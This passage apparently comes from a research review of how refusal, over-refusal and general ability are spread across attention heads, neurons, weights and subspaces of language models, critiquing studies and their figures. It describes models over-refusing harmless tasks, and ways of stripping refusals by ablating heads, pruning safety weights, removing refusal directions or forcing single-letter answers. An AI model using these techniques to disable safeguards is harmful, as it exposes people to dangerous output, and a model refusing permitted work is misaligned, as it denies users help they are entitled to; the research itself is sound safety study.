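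In several experiments, Shi and colleagues gave each task its own half of the heads. To test whether the separation helped, they also trained both tasks on the same half, which kept the number of trainable heads equal. In all five comparisons, using separate halves preserved more accuracy on the first task when the test problems were of a different kind from the training problems. In the clearest case, Qwen3-1.7B lost 0.4 points in mathematics after learning to code with separate heads, and 8.0 points with the same heads.

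Their theory gives one reason why separate heads might interfere little with each other. Heads in a layer add their outputs, and each output depends only on that head's own weights, so one of the two parts of the curvature linking different heads is exactly zero. The other part remains, because later layers respond to the combined output. The result covers only a single layer. It does not apply to standard low-rank updates like those in CAST, because the heads in a layer share one of the two thin matrices.

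The size of the update also mattered. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways, each time on mathematics and then on instructions. When they trained all the weights, including the MLPs, they used a third of the learning rate.

| Weights trained | Change in mathematics during the second task | Gain on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All attention heads | −4.1 | +9.9 |
| Separate halves of the heads | +0.7 | +4.0 |
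| All weights, at a third of the learning rate | −1.0 | +9.2 |

Using separate heads fully preserved the model's mathematical ability, but the model learned less than half as much about following instructions. Training every weight at the lower learning rate preserved nearly all of that ability and most of the gain in instruction following. When coding was the first task, the lower rate again prevented nearly all the forgetting, but the model learned only about as much as it did with separate heads.

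These experiments use small models and no safety training, and they protect a skill that the model has just learned in a known set of heads. When Shi and colleagues reset those heads to their original values, accuracy usually dropped sharply on the first task and was mostly unaffected on the second. Safety tuning, by contrast, has to protect abilities that the model built up over all its earlier training, with every head and MLP taking part.

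## Over-refusal, truthfulness and reasoning at the level of heads

Average benchmark scores miss several ways safety and usefulness can conflict. A model may refuse to translate an alarming sentence, decline a question it could have answered, or drop a refusal after a long chain of thought. Researchers have found heads that influence some of these behaviours, but they rarely checked what else those heads do. Without that check, nobody can tell whether editing or freezing the heads would do more good than harm.

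### Single heads have little effect on over-refusal

Over-refusal depends on the task as well as the topic. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks that involved sensitive text, such as labelling the sentiment of a question about killing someone. The model refused 37 percent of the translation prompts and 24 percent of the requests to pick out keywords, but less than 2 percent of the requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words.

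To look for the heads responsible, they paired prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered, then copied one head's output at the last token from the answered prompt into the refused one. The three most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30, each reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals. None of the 15 heads they list reversed any of ten harmful refusals. Ten cases are too few to show a difference between the two kinds of refusal, because a head that reversed 6 percent of harmful refusals would reverse none of the ten more than half the time.

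Steering the activations at layer 30 alone did far more, cutting over-refusal from 55 to 17.55 percent. The over-refusals may still not be produced at layer 30, because steering acts on the running sum, which by then includes the output of every earlier head and MLP, while patching replaces the contribution of one head. Suppose that the model refuses whenever the running sum exceeds 10 along some direction, and that 40 heads each add 0.3, for a total of 12. Replacing one head's output leaves 11.7, so the model still refuses, but subtracting 3 from the sum leaves 9, so it answers.

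The results therefore suggest that many components contribute to each over-refusal. Self-repair is a less likely explanation for heads this late in the model, since hardly any layers remain after them to compensate. Patching heads in groups would help separate their contribution from the MLPs'.

Over-refusals also look different from correct refusals in the model's activations. In the middle layers, prompts group mainly by task, and a translation prompt the model wrongly refuses lies close to the translation prompts it answers. When Maskey and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each task, one shared direction captured 80 percent of the harmful-refusal directions but only 47 percent of the over-refusal ones. This gap was 33 points in Llama but only 4 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Gemma model, so over-refusal may depend on the task much more in Llama than in the other two.

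Removing the general refusal direction from Llama cut over-refusals from 55 to 25 percent, but it also cut correct refusals of harmful requests from 65 to 20 percent. A method that steers separately for each task did better on both measures. It eliminated over-refusals and left correct refusals at 30 percent, though that is still less than half the original rate. Maskey and colleagues did not measure general utility after any of these interventions or report how steering layer 30 affected harmful requests.

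If over-refusal is this spread out, freezing a quarter of the heads during safety tuning is unlikely to prevent all of it, though patching a finished model can't confirm this.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Son and colleagues found that refusals for lack of knowledge have a direction similar to that of safety refusals. They also looked for heads that contribute to both, by averaging the two directions and scoring each head by how much it wrote along the average.

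In versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tuned for both kinds of refusal, the five highest-scoring heads were concentrated in the last fifth of the layers. In Gemma-2-9B, they were spread between 12 and 60 percent of the way through the model. A rule such as "leave the late heads alone" would therefore not apply to every model family.

Ablating these five heads reduced the activations' component along the shared direction more than ablating random heads did. Son and colleagues chose heads that write along that direction, so this result is partly true by construction. They did not test whether the ablated models refused less often or lost any utility.

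Safety refusals seem to rely more than knowledge refusals on what the two have in common. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the model's activations also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first determines that it will refuse, then determines the reason in its last layers.

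Training for either kind of refusal affected how often the model gave the other. Safety tuning alone raised Llama's refusals of ordinary trivia questions from 17 to 32 percent. Tuning the model only to decline questions beyond its knowledge raised its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 26 to 60 percent.

The order of training mattered even more. Son and colleagues tuned each model in both ways, in either order, on the same data, and updated all the weights. The table gives their results in percent.

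| Model | Training | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 26.4 |
| Llama | Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 15.2 |
| Llama | Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen | None | 69.0 | 62.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen | Knowledge, then safety | 70.5 | 70.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen | Safety, then knowledge | 61.5 | 60.2 | 65.8 |
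| Gemma | None | 71.2 | 47.6 | 82.8 |
| Gemma | Knowledge, then safety | 69.6 | 51.8 | 32.4 |
| Gemma | Safety, then knowledge | 60.3 | 45.3 | 84.2 |

Reversing the order lowered Llama's mathematics score by 31 points. The safety data included helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so finishing with knowledge tuning may have undone what the model had learned about when not to refuse. The models that finished with knowledge tuning also refused more harmful requests, so the two orders were not compared at equal safety.

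Still, the same weights and data produced very different losses, so the damage from training a head can't be a fixed property that a single score captures before training.

### Truthfulness and refusal

Making a model more truthful can make it less safe. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-one update to the MLPs of Llama-3-8B on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then applied the update in reverse, which made the model's answers more accurate. The table gives the results in percent.

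| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Two existing methods for making models more truthful also weakened refusals. But strong steering may weaken refusals partly by disrupting the model's usual wording. One of the published harmful answers begins "I'm't excited to talk about", which looks like a damaged refusal.

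#### How the study identified shared heads

Mahmoud and colleagues blame heads that serve both hallucination (stating false information as fact) and refusal. To find them, they ablated each head while the model processed a right answer and a wrong one, and measured how much the log-probability of each answer fell:

$$I_h(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x;\ \text{without } h), \qquad C_h = I_h(\text{wrong}) - I_h(\text{right})$$

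A head with a positive $C_h$ supports the wrong answer. If ablating a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and raises that of the right answer by 0.1, then $C_h$ is 0.5 − (−0.1) = 0.6. The same calculation identifies heads that support refusal when a refusal replaces the wrong answer and a harmful response replaces the right one.

They report a "notable overlap" between the two groups but do not say how many heads the groups share. Some overlap would occur by chance, since two unrelated lists of 100 heads in a model with 1,024 would share about ten. The method could also produce overlap, because both tests made the model choose between options labelled A and B. A head that helps it pick a letter could score highly in both, even if that head has nothing to do with truth or harm.

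The choice of prompts is another weakness. To find the refusal heads, Mahmoud and colleagues used 157 harmful requests that the steered model had already answered, which favours heads involved in the effect they wanted to explain.

When they altered 20 of the shared heads, the model gave many more harmful answers. This is good evidence that refusal depends on these heads. However, they did not report how the change affected truthfulness or utility, so the experiment does not show that the same heads cause the trade-off.

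#### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

The proposed fix works on features within the heads' outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many possible features with only a few active at a time. They kept features linked to refusal and discarded those also linked to wrong answers. During later fine-tuning, they removed the part of each gradient $g$ that lay in the space $S$ spanned by the refusal features:

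$$g' = g - \Pi_S(g)$$

Here $\Pi_S(g)$ is the projection of $g$ onto that space. This projection protects refusal during capability training, whereas null-space methods use a similar one to protect utility during safety tuning.

They fine-tuned two models on common-sense questions, then repeated the training with 10 percent harmful examples mixed in. Utility is the average over seven tasks, and all figures are percentages.

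| Model and training data | Method | Utility | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmless | Ordinary low-rank | 76.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama, harmless | With projection | 75.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama, partly harmful | Ordinary low-rank | 75.4 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| Llama, partly harmful | With projection | 73.6 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen, harmless | Ordinary low-rank | 76.1 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
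| Qwen, harmless | With projection | 74.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, partly harmful | Ordinary low-rank | 76.2 | 14.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen, partly harmful | With projection | 74.6 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

The method reduced utility by one to two points. Its benefit was large only when the data contained harmful examples, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data did little damage to safety. Llama scored 34.8 percent on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA before training. After training on harmless data, it scored 36.5 percent with the projection and 33.2 percent without it.

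Mahmoud and colleagues also claim a gain of about 19 points in utility over another baseline, "vanilla" fine-tuning, but this figure appears to be wrong. The seven scores they list for the baseline average 68.7, not the 56.2 they report, so the gain is about six points.

The choice of features clearly mattered. When the data included harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers to 40 percent of AdvBench requests with random features protected, compared with 4 percent with the refusal features protected. Whether the choice of heads mattered is less clear, since refusal features from other heads might have worked just as well. The utility tests didn't require written mathematics or measure over-refusal.

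### Why a single-letter answer can hide a refusal

Making a model answer with a letter can also stop it from refusing. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the questions in the original format and again without the answer options.

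The models refused a substantial share of the questions without the options but almost none with them, even among questions that Llama otherwise refused most of the time. With the options, they also answered the questions Llama usually refused correctly about as often as the ones they never refused. The models therefore had the knowledge they declined to give, and their refusals showed up only in the open format.

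The activations also differed between the two formats. At layer 11 of Llama, activations for questions that the model mostly refused in the open format had a cosine similarity of about 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice format, the similarity was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The evidence from Qwen was much weaker.

Epifantsev and colleagues then ranked Llama's heads by how much each directly raised the scores of the four answer letters. Ablating the top ten lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers changed little. These heads compete with refusal, but they explain only a small part of the effect, because the model refuses these questions most of the time in the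 open format.

The instruction to answer with a letter seems to be the main trigger. Adding it lowered the probability of a refusal wherever it appeared in the prompt.

This study concerned hazardous questions, so its relevance to over-refusal is an inference, but results from Son and colleagues make that inference plausible. After safety tuning alone, Llama's correct answers on TriviaQA, which requires written answers, fell from 63 to 49 percent. Its wrong answers hardly changed, so refusals account for nearly all of the drop. On MMLU, it lost less than 6 points. Qwen and Gemma also lost more on TriviaQA than on MMLU. The tests contain different questions, but a model that refuses too readily would produce this pattern.

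Two of the four utility tests in the CAST experiments require a single-letter answer, so average utility probably understates over-refusal. The conflict score has the same problem, because it measures utility with MMLU. Researchers could check this by asking the tuned models MMLU questions without the answer options and counting the refusals.

The answer format also matters for the shared heads that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, because the heads that determine the choice between two letters may not be the ones that produce a written refusal.

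### Safety and reasoning

Reasoning models can become less safe when they reason before answering. *When Thinking Backfires* compares four Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and all four gave more harmful answers with it on. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers rose from 8 to 23 percent, while accuracy on mathematics rose from 12 to 43 percent. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, harmful answers rose from 7 to 14 percent with no real gain in mathematics, so a loss of safety doesn't always come with a gain in ability.

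The effect also depends on how the request is worded. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that models refused more than 99 percent of plainly worded harmful requests, whether they used up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning or none. But when requests were reworded to evade safety training, reasoning usually made the models refuse fewer of them.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to diluted attention. A head's attention shares always add up to one, so a long chain of thought leaves less for the original request. If a head attended equally to all tokens, a 50-token request followed by 4,000 tokens of reasoning would receive just over 1 percent of its attention. Dilution would affect many heads at once, though it would have less effect on those that attend strongly to the request. They did not measure dilution in individual heads. Repeating the request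 after the reasoning raised refusals of reworded requests by 0.4 to 7.6 points in two Qwen3 models. These figures do not cover the effect on utility.

#### Heads that suppress a refusal

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* makes a more specific claim about heads. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed high until the last few tokens, then dropped sharply just before the model began its answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

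To trace the drop, the researchers passed each head's output through the classifier on its own:

$$s_h = w\cdot o_h + b$$

Here $o_h$ is what the head adds to the running sum, and $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and offset. The sign of the score separates heads that push towards refusing from heads that push against it. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusing.

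Ablating the 3 percent of heads that most suppressed refusal (about 30 heads in a model with 1,024) reduced harmful answers to below 10 percent of requests. Before ablation, two of the models gave harmful answers to 19 to 38 percent of requests, depending on the model and the test.

This is some of the better evidence that a few heads can control a safety failure. But the researchers did not measure whether the ablation reduced utility or increased over-refusal. They warn that it could harm performance in other areas, and that removing too many heads can make the model's text collapse.

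They recommend fine-tuning instead, using the examples where the predicted chance of refusal falls most. Training all the weights on 700 such examples cut harmful answers on JailbreakBench from about 32 percent to 5 percent in an 8-billion-parameter model and 3 percent in a 7-billion-parameter one. Their MMLU-Pro scores fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points. Training on the whole set of about 40,000 examples cut harmful answers further, to 2.5 and 1.0 percent, but lowered MMLU-Pro by 2.0 and 2.5 points. Selecting the data therefore reduced the loss in capability without selecting heads, although some of that reduction may reflect the slightly smaller gain in safety.

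*When Thinking Backfires* finds refusal heads, which attend to an empty reasoning section, mainly in the lower layers of Qwen3-4B. This need not contradict the finding of suppressing heads in deeper layers, because the classifier uses the last layer as input. It is therefore more likely to identify heads whose output reaches that layer directly, and can miss early heads that act through later ones. The paper measured the effect of ablating the lower-layer heads only on internal signs of refusal and did not test the effect on utility.

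#### Neurons that matter for both safety and mathematics

The same study did measure both sides of the trade-off for MLP neurons. The researchers compared harmful requests with versions reworded to make a refusal more likely, and picked out the neurons whose activations rose most. Setting these neurons to zero increased harmful answers by 13 points on average and lowered math accuracy by 18 points. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered harmful answers by 2 points and math accuracy by 7.

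Safety and mathematics therefore seem to share some neurons. However, choosing neurons by the largest rise in activation favours neurons that are highly active in general, and removing those might damage almost any ability. A comparison with equally active random neurons would have been fairer.

The researchers also followed these neurons while models trained on mathematics. They measured how much the neurons' activations shrank on harmful requests, $\delta_{\text{safe}}$, and how much they grew on mathematics problems, $\delta_{\text{math}}$, and took the harmonic mean:

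$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}+\delta_{\text{math}}}$$

The result is large only if both changes are large. If one change is 0.4 and the other is 0.1, the result is 0.16. Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, the result had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in harmful answers. The average correlation over four models was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for random neurons, but in one of the four it was only 0.30.

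These experiments measured how much safety models lost when they were trained for mathematics, so they don't show that safety tuning harms mathematics through the same neurons. CAST freezes the MLPs, so any such harm there would have to come from changes in what the retrained heads feed into those neurons.

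## Evidence from neurons, single weights, layers and subspaces

If refusals and general ability depended on different parts of a model, developers could train one without disturbing the other. Researchers have looked for such a separation in attention heads, and also in single weights, neurons, whole layers and linear subspaces. Early studies found small regions that seemed to matter mainly for safety. Later work found that these regions change with the data used to find them, and that much of their overlap also matters for utility.

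### Subtracting the weights that utility needs

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that Llama-2 chat models need for refusing harmful requests but not for other work. They scored every weight twice, once for safety and once for utility. Their main score, SNIP, estimates how much the loss would change if they set the weight to zero:

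$$I(w) = \text{mean}\left|\,w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

$L$ is the loss on refusals of harmful requests when scoring for safety, and the loss on answers to ordinary instructions when scoring for utility. If a weight is 0.2 and its gradient on one example is 0.5, its score on that example is 0.1.

The weights with the highest safety scores also mattered for general ability. When Wei and colleagues removed them from the 7B model, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six tests also fell from 58 to about 35 percent. Guessing would score about 37.5 percent, because the tests have two or four options per question, so the model had lost nearly all the ability they could measure. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so refusing uses many of the same weights as other tasks.

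They therefore subtracted one set from the other. In each row of a weight matrix, let $S^s(q)$ be the top $q$ percent of weights by safety score and $S^u(p)$ the top $p$ percent by utility score. The isolated safety weights are

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p)$$

Suppose a row has ten weights. If the top 30 percent for safety are weights 2, 5 and 9, and the top 40 percent for utility are weights 1, 2, 5 and 7, then removing the utility weights from the safety set leaves only weight 9.

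With suitable values of $p$ and $q$, removing less than 3 percent of the weights made the model answer nearly all harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed above 50 percent. Wei and colleagues did a similar subtraction with directions within each matrix, removing six that mattered for safety and leaving the 96 most important for utility untouched. The model then answered 71 percent of plainly worded harmful requests, and its accuracy was still 58 percent.

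The result for directions is the more convincing of the two. A drop in accuracy from 58 to 50 percent, though it looks small, would remove almost 40 percent of the model's margin over guessing. Neither result shows that the model kept its ability to do written mathematics, because none of the six tests requires a written answer. The safety measure also counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, even if it was nonsense.

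#### Attention and MLP weights

Wei and colleagues also compared the 5 percent of weights ranked most important for safety in each matrix with the 5 percent ranked most important for utility. The two sets overlapped more in attention layers than in MLPs. This is a reason to doubt that attention is the best place for safety tuning, although CAST does all its training there. But a large overlap need not mean a large conflict, because a weight can matter for both safety and utility without the two requiring opposite changes to it.

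They also found that, for over half of the 1,024 heads, a simple classifier reading only that head's output could tell harmful requests from harmless ones more than 95 percent of the time. Information about harm is therefore widespread across heads, and removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers isolated safety less well than the subtraction method did.

#### Freezing the safety weights

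Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken refusals, so Wei and colleagues tried freezing the weights most important for safety. After training on ten examples, the model answered 53 percent of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 23 percent with two-thirds of its weights frozen. After 100 examples, the figures were 94 and 89 percent. Apparently, changes to the unfrozen weights were enough to weaken refusals. Freezing high-conflict heads could fail to protect utility for the same reason, because changes to other heads can still alter the frozen heads' inputs.

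### Neurons shared by safety and helpfulness

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind *SPARD*, studied the MLPs instead. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that an MLP computes, and Llama-2-7B has about 352,000 of them. The researchers trained three pretrained models to follow instructions, then used DPO to make them harmless. Both stages adjusted only a scaling factor for each MLP neuron.

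To find the neurons that safety training had affected, they ran the models from before and after DPO on the same text and compared each neuron's activation $a_i$ at every token $t$ of the response:

$$\text{change}_i = \sqrt{\text{mean}_t\,\bigl(a_i^{\text{before}}(t)-a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\bigr)^2}$$

If a neuron's activation differs by 3 at one token and by 1 at another, its change score is $\sqrt{(9+1)/2}$, or about 2.2.

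They then used a form of activation patching at each token of the response. They ran the safer model, copied the activations of its 20,000 highest-scoring neurons into the earlier model, and used the earlier model to generate the next token. These neurons were 3 to 6 percent of the total, but copying their activations restored more than 90 percent of the safety of the DPO models. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the sets of neurons overlapped by more than 95 percent.

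This is good evidence that a small share of neurons can account for most of a change in safety. But the training could only adjust MLP neurons, so the change had to start there. The models in the CAST experiments still learned to refuse with their MLPs frozen. The place where researchers find safety therefore depends partly on which weights they allow to change.

#### An explanation of the alignment tax

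Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with seven preference datasets covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the neurons that changed most for safety were largely the ones that changed most for helpfulness. The neuron rankings for reasoning and information extraction were much less similar to those for safety and helpfulness.

The next experiment took about 15,000 neurons shared by a model trained to be harmless and a model trained to be helpful, and copied these neurons' activations from one model into the other. In the table, a positive change in harm means the responses became less safe.

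| Model | Activations copied | Change in harm score | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Helpful into harmless | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmless into helpful | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful into harmless | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Harmless into helpful | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Helpful into harmless | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Harmless into helpful | −8.3 | −2.9 |

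In all three models, whatever made the responses more helpful also made them less safe. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because helpfulness and safety need different activation patterns in the same neurons. For example, if helpfulness training would raise a neuron's activation on some prompt from 1 to 2, and safety training would lower it to 0.5, no single value suits both. The published version of the study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, keeps this explanation.

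However, Chen and colleagues measured helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset for testing responses to harmful questions. A model that refuses a harmful question will seem less helpful, so the table mostly reflects a conflict over whether to answer and doesn't show that safety training damages mathematics. The weaker match between safety and reasoning neurons suggests that safety and reasoning are easier to separate. But one of the two reasoning datasets had fewer than 1,000 examples and may have changed the model very little.

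The training method may also have worsened the conflict, because each neuron had one scaling factor for all prompts. Lowering a neuron's activation on harmful requests also lowered it on harmless ones. An ordinary weight update can change a neuron's response to some inputs much more than to others, so two aims can share a neuron without a trade-off if they need different activations on different prompts.

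### Training only the safety neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a closer parallel to CAST in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. They use "neuron" to mean a row or column of a weight matrix, in either attention or an MLP. Their method measures how much the model's internal activations change when a neuron is removed, then selects the neurons whose removal consistently has a large effect across harmful requests. The selected neurons contain less than 1 percent of the model's parameters.

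When Zhao and colleagues safety-tuned only these neurons, the harm score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 65.5 to 2.0 and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 70.8 to 4.5. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the method in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* and reported that general ability did not suffer. The results for random heads suggest that training any part of a model this small may preserve utility, so a comparison with random neurons is essential.

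*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) compares safety neurons with random ones in models that process both text and images. Training the safety neurons consistently gave better results than training an equal share of random neurons from the same layers. Switching off the safety neurons weakened safety much more than switching off random ones, but both had a similar, limited effect on general ability. This is some of the best evidence that a region of a model can matter specifically for safety.

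### Whether ten datasets find the same region

Li and colleagues argue that a real safety region should meet three conditions. Changing it should change the model's safety, changing it should leave other abilities alone, and different sets of harmful requests should identify the same region. Earlier studies had mostly checked the first two, so Li and colleagues tested the third on four methods:

- Wei and colleagues' scoring of single weights, using both SNIP and an alternative score called Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its inputs.
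- Zhao and colleagues' method for finding safety neurons.
- NLSR, which selects the largest entries in the two thin matrices of a low-rank safety update.
- SafeLayer, which looks for a block of consecutive layers.

For the first three methods, they used the original study's harmful requests and nine new samples from a different collection, then identified a region from each of the ten datasets. They measured agreement by intersection over union, which divides the number of components found in every region by the number found in at least one:

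$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R_1\cap R_2\cap\dots\cap R_{10}|}{|R_1\cup R_2\cup\dots\cup R_{10}|}$$

Suppose three datasets identify neurons {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 6}. Three neurons appear in every region and six appear in at least one, so the overlap is 0.5. If neurons 1 and 2 also matter for utility, removing them leaves {3, 4}, {3, 5} and {3, 6}. One neuron out of four then appears in every region, and the overlap falls to 0.25 because two of the three neurons that the regions shared were utility neurons.

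Li and colleagues did the same with a utility region identified from ordinary instructions. The table gives the range over models and settings.

| Method | Component | Overlap | Overlap without the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Low-rank weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

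The figures for neurons imply that safety and utility are closely entangled. In Llama-2-7B, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Imagine that 100 neurons appear in at least one region, so that 62 appear in all ten. If $x$ of those 62 are utility neurons and none of the other 38 are, then

$$\frac{62-x}{100-x} = 0.16$$

which gives $x \approx 55$. Any utility neurons among the other 38 would make $x$ larger still. At least 88 percent of the neurons common to all ten safety regions therefore also belong to the utility region. The same calculation gives at least 82 percent for each of the other three models.

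#### Effects of the choice of data

Overlap was much greater among datasets from the same source than among datasets from different sources. With the neuron method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and utility neurons removed, adding a tenth dataset from the same collection as the other nine lowered the overlap by only 3.3 percent, while adding the dataset from the original study instead lowered it by 23.7 percent.

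Li and colleagues then made datasets that each covered one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For single weights, datasets with more similar meanings produced more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For neurons, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28, so topic explains less of the disagreement between neuron regions.

#### Layers

The first of SafeLayer's two stages compares the model's activations on pairs of harmless prompts with its activations on pairs containing one harmless and one harmful prompt. The two kinds of pair look alike in the early layers and start to differ in the middle layers. Li and colleagues found this pattern with all ten harmful datasets.

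The second stage is supposed to find the exact boundaries of the safety layers by scaling the weights of a block of layers and counting how many harmless but alarming prompts the model refuses. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published counts. The original code for judging refusals was unavailable, so they used GPT-4, which agreed closely with a human judge. The upper boundary also varied with the prompt set. In Llama 3, refusals peaked at layer 13, 16 or 28. The middle layers seem to separate harmful from harmless requests, but there is no good evidence for a precise block of safety layers.

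The CAST maps could have the same limitation. The broad band of conflict in the middle and later layers might be real even if the heads that stand out within it vary between datasets.

### How much the low overlap proves

Li and colleagues treat an overlap of 1 as the ideal, but unrelated regions would have an overlap of almost zero. If ten regions each contained a random 1 percent of the weights, the chance that a given weight was in all ten would be $10^{-20}$. The overlap for the top 1 percent of SNIP weights in Llama-2-7B was 0.29, so at least 29 percent of the weights in each region appeared in all ten. Removing the top 2 percent of utility weights lowered the overlap to 0.18, still far above chance.

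There is therefore a stable core, though its boundary is unstable. Some of this core may be weights that matter for almost any text but were missed when researchers used only one sample of ordinary instructions to find such weights. To check this, researchers could identify regions from ten sets of harmless prompts and measure their overlap. If these regions overlap about as much as the safety regions do, the instability comes from the methods and has little to do with safety.

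The very low overlap figures for NLSR are weak evidence, because different thin matrices can produce the same update. In an update $BA$, swapping two columns of $B$ and the matching two rows of $A$ moves many of the entries but leaves the product unchanged. Training on two datasets could therefore produce the same update even though the matrices appear to barely overlap.

Redundancy could also lower the overlap. If either of two groups of neurons can produce a refusal, a method may identify the first group from one dataset and the second from another. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons may compensate when a safety region is frozen, and that the region may exist without a precise boundary. They present their findings as a test of whether the methods are consistent, and accept that the methods can still be useful in particular settings.

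Chen and colleagues found close agreement between random seeds, which is compatible with all this because they used the same training data each time. *Who Transfers Safety?* provides some evidence of agreement across different data. It identifies safety neurons separately for each language, then finds a very small subset that regulates safety across languages. But a translated request can keep its meaning, so agreement may be easier between languages than between different kinds of harm.

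### Directions that strengthen both utility and harm

Safety might also lie along directions that combine many weights, in which case no list of weights or neurons would capture it well. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version. For every matrix, they then found the output directions that alignment had changed most. If the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ of these directions, the projection onto them is

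$$P_k = U_kU_k^{\top}$$

They fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, which produced an update $\Delta$, and then added only $P_k\Delta$ to the aligned weights. If the top directions were specific to safety, this should preserve much of the effect of the harmful training but little of the gain in mathematics.

One control projected the update onto a random selection of the alignment directions, and the other onto directions from a random matrix. All three projections kept about the same amount of the update's squared length, so any difference in behaviour would have to come from which directions they kept.

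The table shows how much of the full effect remained when half of the directions were kept. The percentages are calculated from the published scores, which are accuracy on GSM8K for mathematics and a rating from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. "Random" means a random selection of the alignment directions.

| Model | Mathematics gain, top directions | Mathematics gain, random | Harm increase, top directions | Harm increase, random |
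|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

The top directions kept more of both effects in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training in these directions has a large effect on behaviour, and that the directions don't encode safety in particular. In four of the five models, however, choosing the top directions made more difference to harm than to mathematics. The gap was largest in Llama-2-7B, where the difference was 31 points for harm and 10 for mathematics. The directions may therefore be partly specific to safety, though the comparison is rough because the full gain in mathematics was only 7 to 23 points and the published scores are rounded.

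In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the mathematics data with a mix containing 20 percent harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay along the top alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness by about as much and mathematical ability by less, so removing the alignment directions was not a useful way to filter out harmful training.

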